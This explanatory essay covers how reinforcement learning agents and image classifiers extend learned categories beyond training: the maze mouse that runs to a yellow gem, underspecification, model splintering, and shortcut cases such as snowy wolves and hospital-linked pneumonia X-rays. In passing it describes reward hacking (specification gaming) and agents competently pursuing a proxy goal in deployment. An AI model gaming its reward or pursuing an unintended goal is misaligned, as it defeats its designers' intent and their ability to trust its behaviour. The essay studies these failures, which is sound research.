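# How reinforcement learning agents extend learned categories beyond their training

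## What it means for an agent to learn and extend a category

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers have used it to play board games, control robots and, more recently, shape the behaviour of language models. The agent receives rewards as it acts, rather than a list of correct actions, and a training procedure adjusts it so that actions that preceded high rewards become more likely.

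An agent trained by reinforcement learning sorts objects through its behaviour, approaching some, avoiding others and ignoring the rest. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a small game in which the agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster runs into it. After enough play, its movements distinguish between apples, monsters and everything else. But training covers only part of what an agent may later meet, so it has to extend these categories to objects that brought it neither reward nor penalty in training. It can extend them in ways the designer did not want while remaining as skilful as before.

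### Learning from reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, drawn on the screen as a mouse, to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. A program generates each maze and places the line at random. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), who rebuilt the experiment in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, report that the mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, with random layouts and background textures, and that the agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the line and no other reward.

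At each step the agent receives an observation, here a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of the maze, encoded as 12,288 numbers that give the strength of red, green and blue at each pixel. It responds with an action: up, down, left or right. An episode is one attempt at one maze, and it ends when the mouse reaches the line or after 500 steps. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers. These start out more or less arbitrary, so at first the mouse wanders and finds the line by luck.

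Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Langosco and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.999. A line worth 10 counts for about 9.8 after a delay of 20 steps and about 8.2 after 200, which is enough to favour short routes over many episodes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) train agents to search similar mazes for coloured shapes, but penalise each step directly. An agent gets +1 at the goal and −0.1 for every other step, so one that never reaches the goal in the full 200 steps ends up at −20.

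A mouse that finds the line on its fortieth move has made forty decisions, some good and some pointless, but receives a single reward for all of them. Many methods therefore train a second component, the critic, which estimates how much return will follow from a given situation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how this estimate is used as a baseline. If the return is higher than the critic's estimate, training makes the actions that led to it more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. The policy in such a system is called the actor. Langosco and colleagues used a method of this kind in which the actor and critic share the same image-processing layers.

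After training, the actor alone chooses the moves, and it works from the picture, which does not include reward. If the objects in the maze change, the mouse cannot detect that the object it is running towards no longer gives a reward.

### Categories without names

At some point in this process the mouse acquires a target, though nothing inside the network need correspond to the words "yellow line". A category here is a class of objects, situations or requests that a system treats alike, whether or not the system has a name for that class. Researchers on animal behaviour use the word in much the same way. *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* describes a category as a set of things that one can in some way treat as equivalent.

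In the classic demonstration of category learning, described by Pusch, Clark and colleagues (2022) in *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, the psychologists Herrnstein and Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking at photographs with people in them, but not for pecking at photographs without people. The birds learned to tell the photographs apart, which they could have done by rote, but they also sorted photographs they had never seen. Pusch and colleagues call this kind of transfer the hallmark of category learning. Pigeons can also learn groups of pictures that experimenters have put together at random, though far more slowly, but learning a random group gives them no basis for classifying new pictures, as learning a category does.

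The pigeons had no word for "person". Because an observer sees only which pictures they peck, it is unclear whether they had learned "person" or some cluster of features common in photographs of people.

Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour fits that goal, without requiring that the system represent the goal internally or desire it. Brown and Young apply this idea by running 100 episodes for each pair of objects, in mazes that contain both, and counting how often the agent reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither. They define the agent's preferences as these frequencies. The frequencies can mislead, because an agent heading for one object may cross another by accident. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek placed an invisible object in the maze, their agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to a yellow line.

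Supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers, specifies categories much more directly, because the program learns from examples labeled with the correct answer. A designer who wants a detector of lines collects pictures, including, if careful, some of yellow things that are not lines, and labels each one "line" or "not a line". The program may still learn the wrong rule from these pictures, but every one is labeled according to the category the designer intended.

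Reward marks the category only indirectly. The mouse gets 10 points for entering a particular square, and many things are true at that moment: the object is yellow, it is a diagonal line, it is the only object in the maze, and the mouse has just come down a corridor to reach it. The reward is the same whichever of these facts the designer cared about.

The pigeons had an advantage here, because the photographs without people gave them something to tell the others apart from. The mouse never met a second object in training. To collect full reward it had only to distinguish the line from the walls, the floor and the background. (In some of their training mazes Brown and Young do include a distractor, an object that has no effect on the reward.)

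### The yellow gem and the red line

The extension of a category is the set of things that a system treats as members, including things absent from its training. A system over-extends a category when it includes things the designer meant to exclude, and under-extends it when it leaves out things the designer meant to include. Linguists use the same terms for children's early vocabulary. A child who calls every four-legged animal a dog over-extends the word, and a child who uses it only for the family pet under-extends it. Both terms compare the system with what somebody intended, so they apply only when that intention is clear.

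Extension matters most for things that are out of distribution, meaning things of a kind that training contained very rarely or not at all. A thing can be new without being out of distribution. Langosco and colleagues typically trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The next maze from the same generator would have corridors the mouse has never run, but it would still be a maze of the familiar kind, with a yellow line in it. Coping with such a maze is a real accomplishment, and *Reinforcement Learning* treats generalization across generated levels as a problem in its own right, but it is still generalization within the distribution. A maze with a red line would be out of distribution, even if its corridors were ordinary.

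That is the kind of maze in which Langosco and colleagues then tested the mouse. They took the yellow line away and put in two objects at random places, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Two colours and two shapes make four possible objects:

| Object | In the training mazes | If the designer meant lines | If the designer meant yellow things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Always, worth 10 | Member | Member |
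| Yellow gem | Never | Not a member | Member |
| Red line | Never | Member | Not a member |
| Red gem | Never | Not a member | Not a member |

Training filled only one of the four rows. The number of mazes does not help, because the generator varied the layout, the textures and the position of the yellow line, but never the line's colour or shape. Given a yellow gem and a red line, a mouse that goes by colour will run to the gem, and one that goes by shape will run to the line. A mouse whose target has to be both yellow and a line will find no target, although it may bump into one of the objects as it wanders.

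If the designer meant lines, a mouse that runs to the gem over-extends the category. It probably under-extends it too, since it passed over a red line that should have counted. We can't be sure, because a choice between two objects shows only which one the mouse favours, and it might still go to the red line if there were nothing else in the maze. If the designer meant yellow things, running to the gem is correct, and a mouse that chooses the red line makes the errors instead.

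The gaps grow quickly with more colours and shapes. Brown and Young train their simplest agents on a single kind of object, then test them on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They point out that the training objective does not constrain what an agent does when it faces a new pair.

### Wrong reward and wrong generalization

An agent may do something its designer did not want because the reward encourages that behaviour. It may also have lost its skill and no longer act competently towards any goal. Or it may have kept its skill but used it to pursue the wrong class of things, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

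Loss of skill is usually the easiest to recognise. In mazes of 5 by 5 squares, the trained agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek took 4 steps on average to reach a goal, while an agent moving at random took 96. Shah and colleagues flipped the view of an agent that had learned to navigate a three-dimensional world, and it got stuck near the top of the map. A mouse that runs straight to a yellow gem has not lost its skill at navigating.

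A wrong reward and a wrong generalization can be hard to tell apart because they can produce the same behavior. Suppose a designer wants a mouse to collect lines, but a coding error gives a reward of 10 for any yellow object, and the training mazes contain yellow gems. A mouse that learns to collect the gems earns a high score, so the fault is in the code. This is an example of specification gaming, also called reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with Nick Bostrom's imagined agent that turns the world into a paper clip factory because its user rewarded paper clips and forgot to set any limits.

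If the code rewards only lines, a mouse that runs to the gem gets no reward, and the reward function contains no mistake to correct. Langosco and colleagues use this to distinguish goal misgeneralization, where the unwanted behaviour scores poorly, from reward misspecification, where it scores highly. Shah and colleagues base the distinction on feedback, which is incorrect in specification gaming but only underspecified in goal misgeneralization. The mouse's rewards were all correct, but they were compatible with more than one goal.

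They also borrow a scheme from Ortega and colleagues that separates the objective designers have in mind, the objective they write down, and the objective that best describes what the system does. A bad reward is a mismatch between the first two, while a wrong generalization is a mismatch between the last two. Correcting the reward function fixes the first problem, but it doesn't help a mouse that never encountered a gem in training.

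The maze experiment fits this scheme a little awkwardly. The agent was rewarded for reaching the goal object, which was always a yellow line, and nothing in training depended on whether a red line would have counted. Langosco and colleagues therefore say that a run to the gem is goal misgeneralization if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attach the same condition. Without such an intention, the mouse's category has an extension but cannot be wrong. Real designers may well lack such an intention more often than the definitions suggest. Someone who has only worked with yellow lines may never have asked whether a red one counts, and then the intended category has the same three empty rows as the training.

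## Why limited training leaves a category's boundary undetermined

Training with yellow lines leaves open whether the mouse's category includes the red line, the yellow gem or the red gem. Each can be in or out, so there are 2³ = 8 possible categories, and a mouse with any of them would collect the same reward in every training maze. Training on just one of the 24 objects that Brown and Young used in their tests leaves 2²³ possible categories, or more than eight million.

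### Rules that fit equally well

Shah and colleagues describe the problem in terms that apply to any learning system. A network computes a function f_θ, where θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, and training looks for a θ that scores well on the training data. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on those data but behave differently on later data. The score does not distinguish between them, so which one training finds depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to arrive at some rules that fit the data rather than others. It also depends on chance, such as the numbers the network happened to start with.

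D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Held-out data are examples that developers set aside for testing, drawn from the same source as the training data. Testing on them is the standard check in machine learning, and it detects a model that has only memorised its training examples. It can't distinguish the eight kinds of mouse, which all pass because the held-out mazes contain yellow lines too.

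Even a small model can be underspecified. One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a textbook model of an epidemic with two parameters, a transmission rate b and an average infectious period D. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate b − 1/D. That difference can be estimated from early data, but b and D can't be estimated separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day both when b is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days (0.3 − 0.1) and when b is 0.7 per day and D is 2 days (0.7 − 0.5). The early curves are the same, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

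In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, two forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started. They had generated the data from the same model they fitted, so the forecasts differed because the early data were not enough to determine the peak. The same thing happens in large networks. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated ones the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

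D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data favour the wrong rule. For the latter, they cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink may have carried information that was not otherwise in the picture, in which case a classifier that ignored it would have scored worse. By contrast, a mouse that goes for lines gives up no reward in training. In an underspecified problem, the intended rule is already among the best-scoring ones, so a designer who finds a way to favour it need not sacrifice training performance.

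*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning in a proof about goals. It defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. If the goals diverge sharply outside training, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, then the method may return one that competently pursues the unintended goal in new conditions.

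One example is a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. It might learn to recognise correct code, or code that this engineer would call correct. The two rules give the same labels in training but differ on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to spot.

This proof depends heavily on its assumption that the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training. Such a method has no inductive bias that excludes the bad agents, but real training methods have strong biases. The proof rules out a guarantee based on training performance alone.

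### Behaviour does not reveal the goal either

An observer trying to work out what the trained mouse is after faces the same difficulty. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem, pointed out that infinitely many reward functions may fit the observed behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the harmless reasons for this from the serious one.

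It is harmless if two reward functions differ only in their units. Multiply every reward by a positive number a and add a constant c to each, and over an endless run the return G becomes

aG + c/(1 − γ),

which ranks all policies exactly as before. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares are the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A constant reward also fits any behaviour whatever, since an agent with nothing to gain may do as it likes. Amin and Singh call all this representational unidentifiability, and no experiment removes it.

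The serious case is experimental unidentifiability, in which two reward functions would lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a grid in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The observed paths fit a reward for x alone, but they also fit a smaller additional reward for a square y, which the agent passes through when a shortest path allows it. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route can show that y is rewarding, and a further arrangement shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

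The remedy is to change the environment. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could set up any environment would need only a few, with the number growing as the logarithm of the number of squares. Real experimenters have less freedom. In simulations on 10-by-10 grids, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls, even the best analysis of a single maze had a maximum error of more than 5, when the best square was worth 10.

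Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization can arise when an agent doesn't encounter situations that separate its own goal from the intended one until after training. The designer would learn more about the mouse's goal from a few dozen mazes with a yellow gem and a red line than from a million with yellow lines.

Knowing the goal would not be enough to predict everything, however. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and tries to maximise the share of good outcomes. It has learned the effects of both treatments accurately, in patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. Then it meets patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure good. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models, that is, two accounts of how treatment, blood pressure and outcome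 hang together, which fit all the earlier observations equally well. Their equations give these rates of good outcomes:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, under either world model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under one world model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the other | 80% | 40% |

The earlier observations include good blood pressure only in people who had it without a drug. They do not show what happens when a drug produces it in everyone else, so the two models can differ on this. An AI that picks the worse treatment for these patients may have the goal its designers wanted but a mistaken belief about the world. An observer who sees only the prescriptions could easily mistake this for a wrong goal. Bellot and colleagues also prove that past behaviour sometimes rules out a decision in new conditions, more often if those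 conditions were already common in training.

### Two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient

When several rules fit the training equally well, the ambiguity can do harm only if the agent later meets a case where they disagree. It can lead to goal misgeneralization only if the agent is also competent enough to pursue a goal. Langosco and colleagues accordingly suggest two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later.

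Without varied training, agents tend to memorise sequences of moves that work in the training environment and fail when the environment changes, which is a capability failure. The need for a proxy follows from the agent's success in training. If it earned high reward while pursuing some goal, that goal must have correlated with reward there.

An agent will not necessarily learn the proxy when both conditions are met. The yellow-line mazes meet both conditions whether the designer wants the mouse to seek lines, with colour as the proxy, or yellow things, with shape as the proxy. A mouse that runs to the yellow gem has learned the proxy only if the designer wanted lines.

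The conditions are also easy to meet. Langosco and colleagues note that almost every real-world problem calls for varied training, and that complex environments are full of proxies. They conclude that inductive bias mostly determines whether an agent learns the intended goal or a proxy, and they expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features, or on features that suit the network. It may also be easier because the agent attains it more often and so gets more frequent guidance.

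Langosco and colleagues draw an analogy to human evolution, which selected for descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things, such as food and love. They also cite work by Singh and colleagues suggesting that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it. In that case, learning the proxy is not a malfunction, at least while the proxy still leads to the intended goal. These expectations are reasonable, but they are not a tested theory, and Langosco and colleagues leave it to future work to find out which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

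### How a proxy can pass as near-optimal

In the yellow-line mazes, the proxy and the intended goal always lead to the same result, which is unusual. A large and varied training set will often include a few situations where their results differ. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when these few situations may not be enough to correct the agent.

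They treat an environment as a collection of levels, each a particular configuration, such as one maze with its objects. There is a true goal and a proxy goal, and returns range from 0 to 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there never discourages an agent that pursues the proxy optimally. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true return more than C below the best possible in that level.

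Suppose lines are the true goal, yellow things are the proxy, and each episode ends at the first object the mouse reaches. A maze with only a yellow line is non-distinguishing. A maze with a yellow gem and a red line is distinguishing, because a mouse that follows the proxy goes to the gem and earns nothing. If a maze has a yellow line and a yellow gem at equal distances, going to either is optimal for the proxy, but going to the gem loses reward. This maze still counts as distinguishing, since the definition requires only one proxy-optimal policy that loses reward. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the full name "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

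Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with α smaller than β. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In practice, training never finds the best policy, so suppose it may return any policy whose average true return is within ε of the best.

By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within this tolerance is optimal for the proxy in deployment, but its true return there is more than βC below the best possible.

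The proof constructs such a policy. It acts optimally for the proxy in every level, and in C-distinguishing levels, where several behaviors may be optimal for the proxy, it chooses one that loses more than C. In training, it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels. The distinguishing levels make up a share α, and it loses at most 1 in each because returns range from 0 to 1, so its average loss is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

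Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 2%, 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and C is 0.8:

- loss in training ≤ α × 1 = 0.01, which is within ε = 0.02
- loss in deployment > β × C = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Out of 10,000 training mazes, 100 would be distinguishing. A mouse that failed completely in all 100 would lower its average by only 0.01, so a designer who accepts any average within 0.02 of the best would accept it. In deployment, the same mouse would earn less than 0.28 on average, although it would navigate just as well. If α is 0, the theorem applies even when ε is 0, so perfect optimisation does not help when policies earn exactly the same average in training.

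The theorem proves that a bad policy is possible but does not give the probability that training will find it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model inductive bias. Some policies within the tolerance pursue the true goal everywhere, and nothing in the proof makes them less likely. An α above ε does not guarantee safety. Because the policy in this formalism can see which level it is in, it could behave well in the distinguishing levels included in training and still follow the proxy in other kinds of distinguishing levels.

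Their experiments suggest that the danger is real but that no single value of α marks where it begins. With ordinary training, agents followed the proxy in two of three grid-worlds until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the remaining one, 1% was enough for the agent to learn the true goal. Nobody knows the effective ε of such a training run in advance, so the theorem could not have predicted either figure. (A second theorem shows that near-optimal training against the worst possible mix of levels, instead of a fixed one, would close the gap.)

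### When the designer's concept breaks down

The theorem assumes that there is a true goal with a definite return in every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and concede that in practice a reward function may be wrong in just these rare cases. Friedl and colleagues make a related assumption, that developers and agent describe the world with the same variables. These assumptions are often harmless, since a designer who wants lines knows how to judge a red one, but a new situation can also leave the designer without an answer.

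The researcher Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this model splintering. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he defines it as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which someone has built a goal. He describes a continuum of cases, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes in the basic account of what the world contains, after which it may be quite unclear how to apply the old concept.

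Some old concepts have a single successor. For example, the Newtonian concept of energy has one in relativity. Temperature has at least two: the quantity physicists define through energy and entropy, and the sensation of a hot or cold day. The ancient Greek elements air and fire have no real successor in physics, although the old prediction that a stone sinks in a pond still holds.

Values splinter too. Armstrong thinks the concept of human rights has been fairly easy to extend because humans happen to be clearly divided from everything else, and he thinks the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses because the division is less clear there. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the concept would be much more complicated. *Beyond the human training distribution* makes a similar point by imagining an AI-run company whose way of creating teddies raises questions about human tissue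 and sentient beings. Most people have never had to judge such a case, so they would be beyond their own moral training data and would look for analogies with what they already value.

An object can be out of distribution for the agent but still easy for the designer to classify. A red line is new to the mouse, but the person who asked for lines knows that it is one. With a diagonal row of small yellow gems, the designer may not know whether it counts as a line, even after inspecting every pixel. Labels won't help until someone decides whether such a row should be labeled a line.

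Whether the mouse's choice is an error depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer's intention covers the case, a choice that goes against it is an error, even if the designer never wrote the intention down or thought about the case in advance.

Most of what people intend is unstated in this way. No designer specifies that lines should still count next year, but a mouse that stopped collecting them on New Year's Day would plainly be wrong. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. All evidence from before that date fits "grue" as well as "green". The interviewer, Daniel Filan, offers Armstrong a modern version, in which a wish for a high bank balance becomes a wish for a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong would ignore such flips unless there is some sign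 of them in what the person has said or done.

With the row of gems, training left open a question that the designer had not answered either. Calling the mouse's choice an error would only record a decision that the designer made afterwards, and another sensible designer, or the same one on another day, might decide differently.

A concept with unclear edges can still rule out many outcomes. Armstrong says that people who have not thought through how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth have no definite answer, and that several answers are possible. But most of the answers people would give do not lead to a world without art or a world without living people. An agent that brought about either world would be wrong by nearly all of those answers, even though nobody could say which answer was correct.

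## How image classifiers misapply the categories they learn

Image classifiers learn from labelled pictures instead of rewards, but they also misapply their categories to new cases. Researchers have measured these errors in detail because classifiers are easier to test than agents. Classifiers often make these errors because they have learned to respond partly to something that accompanied a class in training, such as the background. A classifier with a fixed list of labels also makes errors when a picture fits none of them, because it must still assign one.

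### Stars, moons and cows

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes could appear in the other corners. It had learned to classify the shapes by their location rather than their form. Counting white pixels would also have separated the stars from the moons in training, since the moons were smaller.

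They call such a rule a shortcut. It does well on the training data and on held-out data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically. As with the yellow gem, the rule counts as a mistake only because people expect stars and moons to differ in shape. The type of network also matters. A convolutional network, which looks for the same features everywhere in a picture, could not have relied on position, though it might still have counted pixels.

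Animals do this too. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for the smell.

Image classifiers often rely on the background of a photograph when labelling what is in it. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial labelling service a picture of a cow in an Alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow", which is an example of under-extension. Geirhos and colleagues describe the opposite error, over-extension, in which a network labels a green hillside without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep. A classifier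 that relies on grass will tend to make both errors.

Training encourages this because the classifier only has to tell the classes apart. It can use any feature that separates them, whether or not that feature is part of the animal. Even a feature of the animal may be the wrong one to rely on. For example, many networks classify objects by surface texture and largely ignore shape. Collecting more photographs doesn't necessarily help, since cows spend most of their time on grass.

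### Animals at unfamiliar sites

Beery and colleagues used camera traps to measure how often a classifier fails, which a few odd pictures of cows can't show. Biologists leave these cameras in the wild to take a picture whenever something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. The team used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on ten of the sites to recognise 15 kinds of animal. They tested it on pictures taken at the same ten sites on different days, and on pictures from nine sites it had never seen.

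Excluding pictures without an animal, the classifier was wrong on 19.06% of pictures from familiar sites and 41.04% of pictures from new ones. Both sets of pictures came from the same region and showed the same kinds of animals, with a similar overall mix of species, so a change in the animals probably does not explain the difference.

When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new sites was now 2.4 times the rate at familiar sites, up from 2.2 times before cropping. The experiment shows that the learned categories depended on the site. It does not show which features of the site were responsible, because a cropped picture still contains a little background and keeps the site's lighting, viewing angle and camera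 type.

### The wolves and the tanks

Probably the most popular example of a shortcut is a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow. For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues created this flaw on purpose by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

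The researchers wanted to find out whether people would notice that the classifier relied on snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each picture had driven the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment is small but provides decent evidence about explanations, though it provides none about how often classifiers learn such rules by accident.

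Ribeiro and colleagues also gave a less contrived example, using text instead of pictures. A classifier of messages from online discussion groups was right on 94.0% of held-out messages but only 57.3% of a separate set of texts about religion. A second version, from which they had removed many features that would not carry over, scored 88.6% on the held-out messages and 69.0% on the religion texts. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the first version, which did worse on the religion texts. A classifier that ignores the shortcut can look worse on held-out data, as with the surgical ink in D'Amour and colleagues' example.

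In an older, unconfirmed story, the US Army trains a network to find camouflaged tanks, then discovers that it has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions also contradict each other about what the network detected (the weather, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed) and whether its task was to find tanks or to tell American ones from Russian ones. According to the essay, the story probably began in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised the possibility of such an error at a conference talk. The essay also notes a 2017 retelling of the wolf experiment that describes the deliberate flaw as an accident.

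### Pneumonia and the hospital

Medicine has well-documented cases of image classifiers misapplying a category. Writers often cite *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018) for a classifier that was more likely to label a skin lesion cancerous if there was a ruler in the photograph. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers would appear more often in training photographs of cancer. Writers usually describe the case without giving a figure for how much the ruler mattered.

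The figures are much better for chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 of them from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

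Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the first score has little to do with lungs. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule could therefore ignore the X-ray and rank every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient. For a rule with only two scores, and ties counted as half, the AUC is the average of these two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and got 0.861.

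This information is useless within a single hospital, because it gives every patient there the same score. Tested on one hospital at a time, the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, roughly what networks trained on one hospital scored on their own hospital's patients. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore looks less severe. The single-hospital networks scored lower there, at 0.756 and 0.725, although these estimates are all rough because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The main problem was the 0.931, which would have led a hospital to expect far too much from the network.

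To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Overall, 5% had pneumonia in every group, and only the split between the sources changed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
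| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the correlation between hospital and diagnosis grew stronger, the network performed better on images from the hospitals it was trained on but tended to perform worse on images from other hospitals. This is stronger evidence than the camera traps provide, because the experimenters changed the correlation and kept other conditions much the same.

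Removing the clue would be difficult. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but covering the token would make little difference, because most other parts of the image also reveal the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 patches, an average of about 36 patches were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

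Testing at other hospitals exposes this kind of shortcut but may not expose others. Zech and colleagues point out that patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest tube when they are X-rayed. A classifier that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

### Whether newer systems still fail at new sites

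The 2018 results changed how researchers test image classifiers. According to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), the test pictures in the yearly iWildCam animal-recognition contests from 2018 to 2021 all came from cameras not used in the training set.

*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports on a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that had an AUC of 0.76 on its original data and 0.67 on a second set. Both sets came from the same institution, but the second ran almost a year longer, to the beginning of 2022. The drop could come from a shortcut or from a change in the patients or the disease, and the two AUCs alone don't distinguish between these.

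*WildIng* (2026) presents a wildlife classifier meant to cope with a change of region, and evaluates it on savanna pictures from Africa and on Beery and colleagues' pictures from the American Southwest. This is a harder test than Beery and colleagues' own, which stayed within one region. So moving a classifier to a new place was still a research problem in 2026. That doesn't show how often the large vision-language models of that year, which learn from pictures and text together, would miss a cow on a beach, and error rates from 2018 are a poor guide to that.

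### A label for every picture

A classifier of handwritten digits has ten outputs. If it gets a picture of a shoe, it computes ten scores, just as it would for a digit, and a standard last step called softmax turns them into probabilities. With scores f₁ to f_K for K labels, the probability of label k is

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)).

These probabilities always add up to 100%. The classifier has no eleventh output for "not a digit", so it comes closest to rejecting the shoe when it gives each digit 10%.

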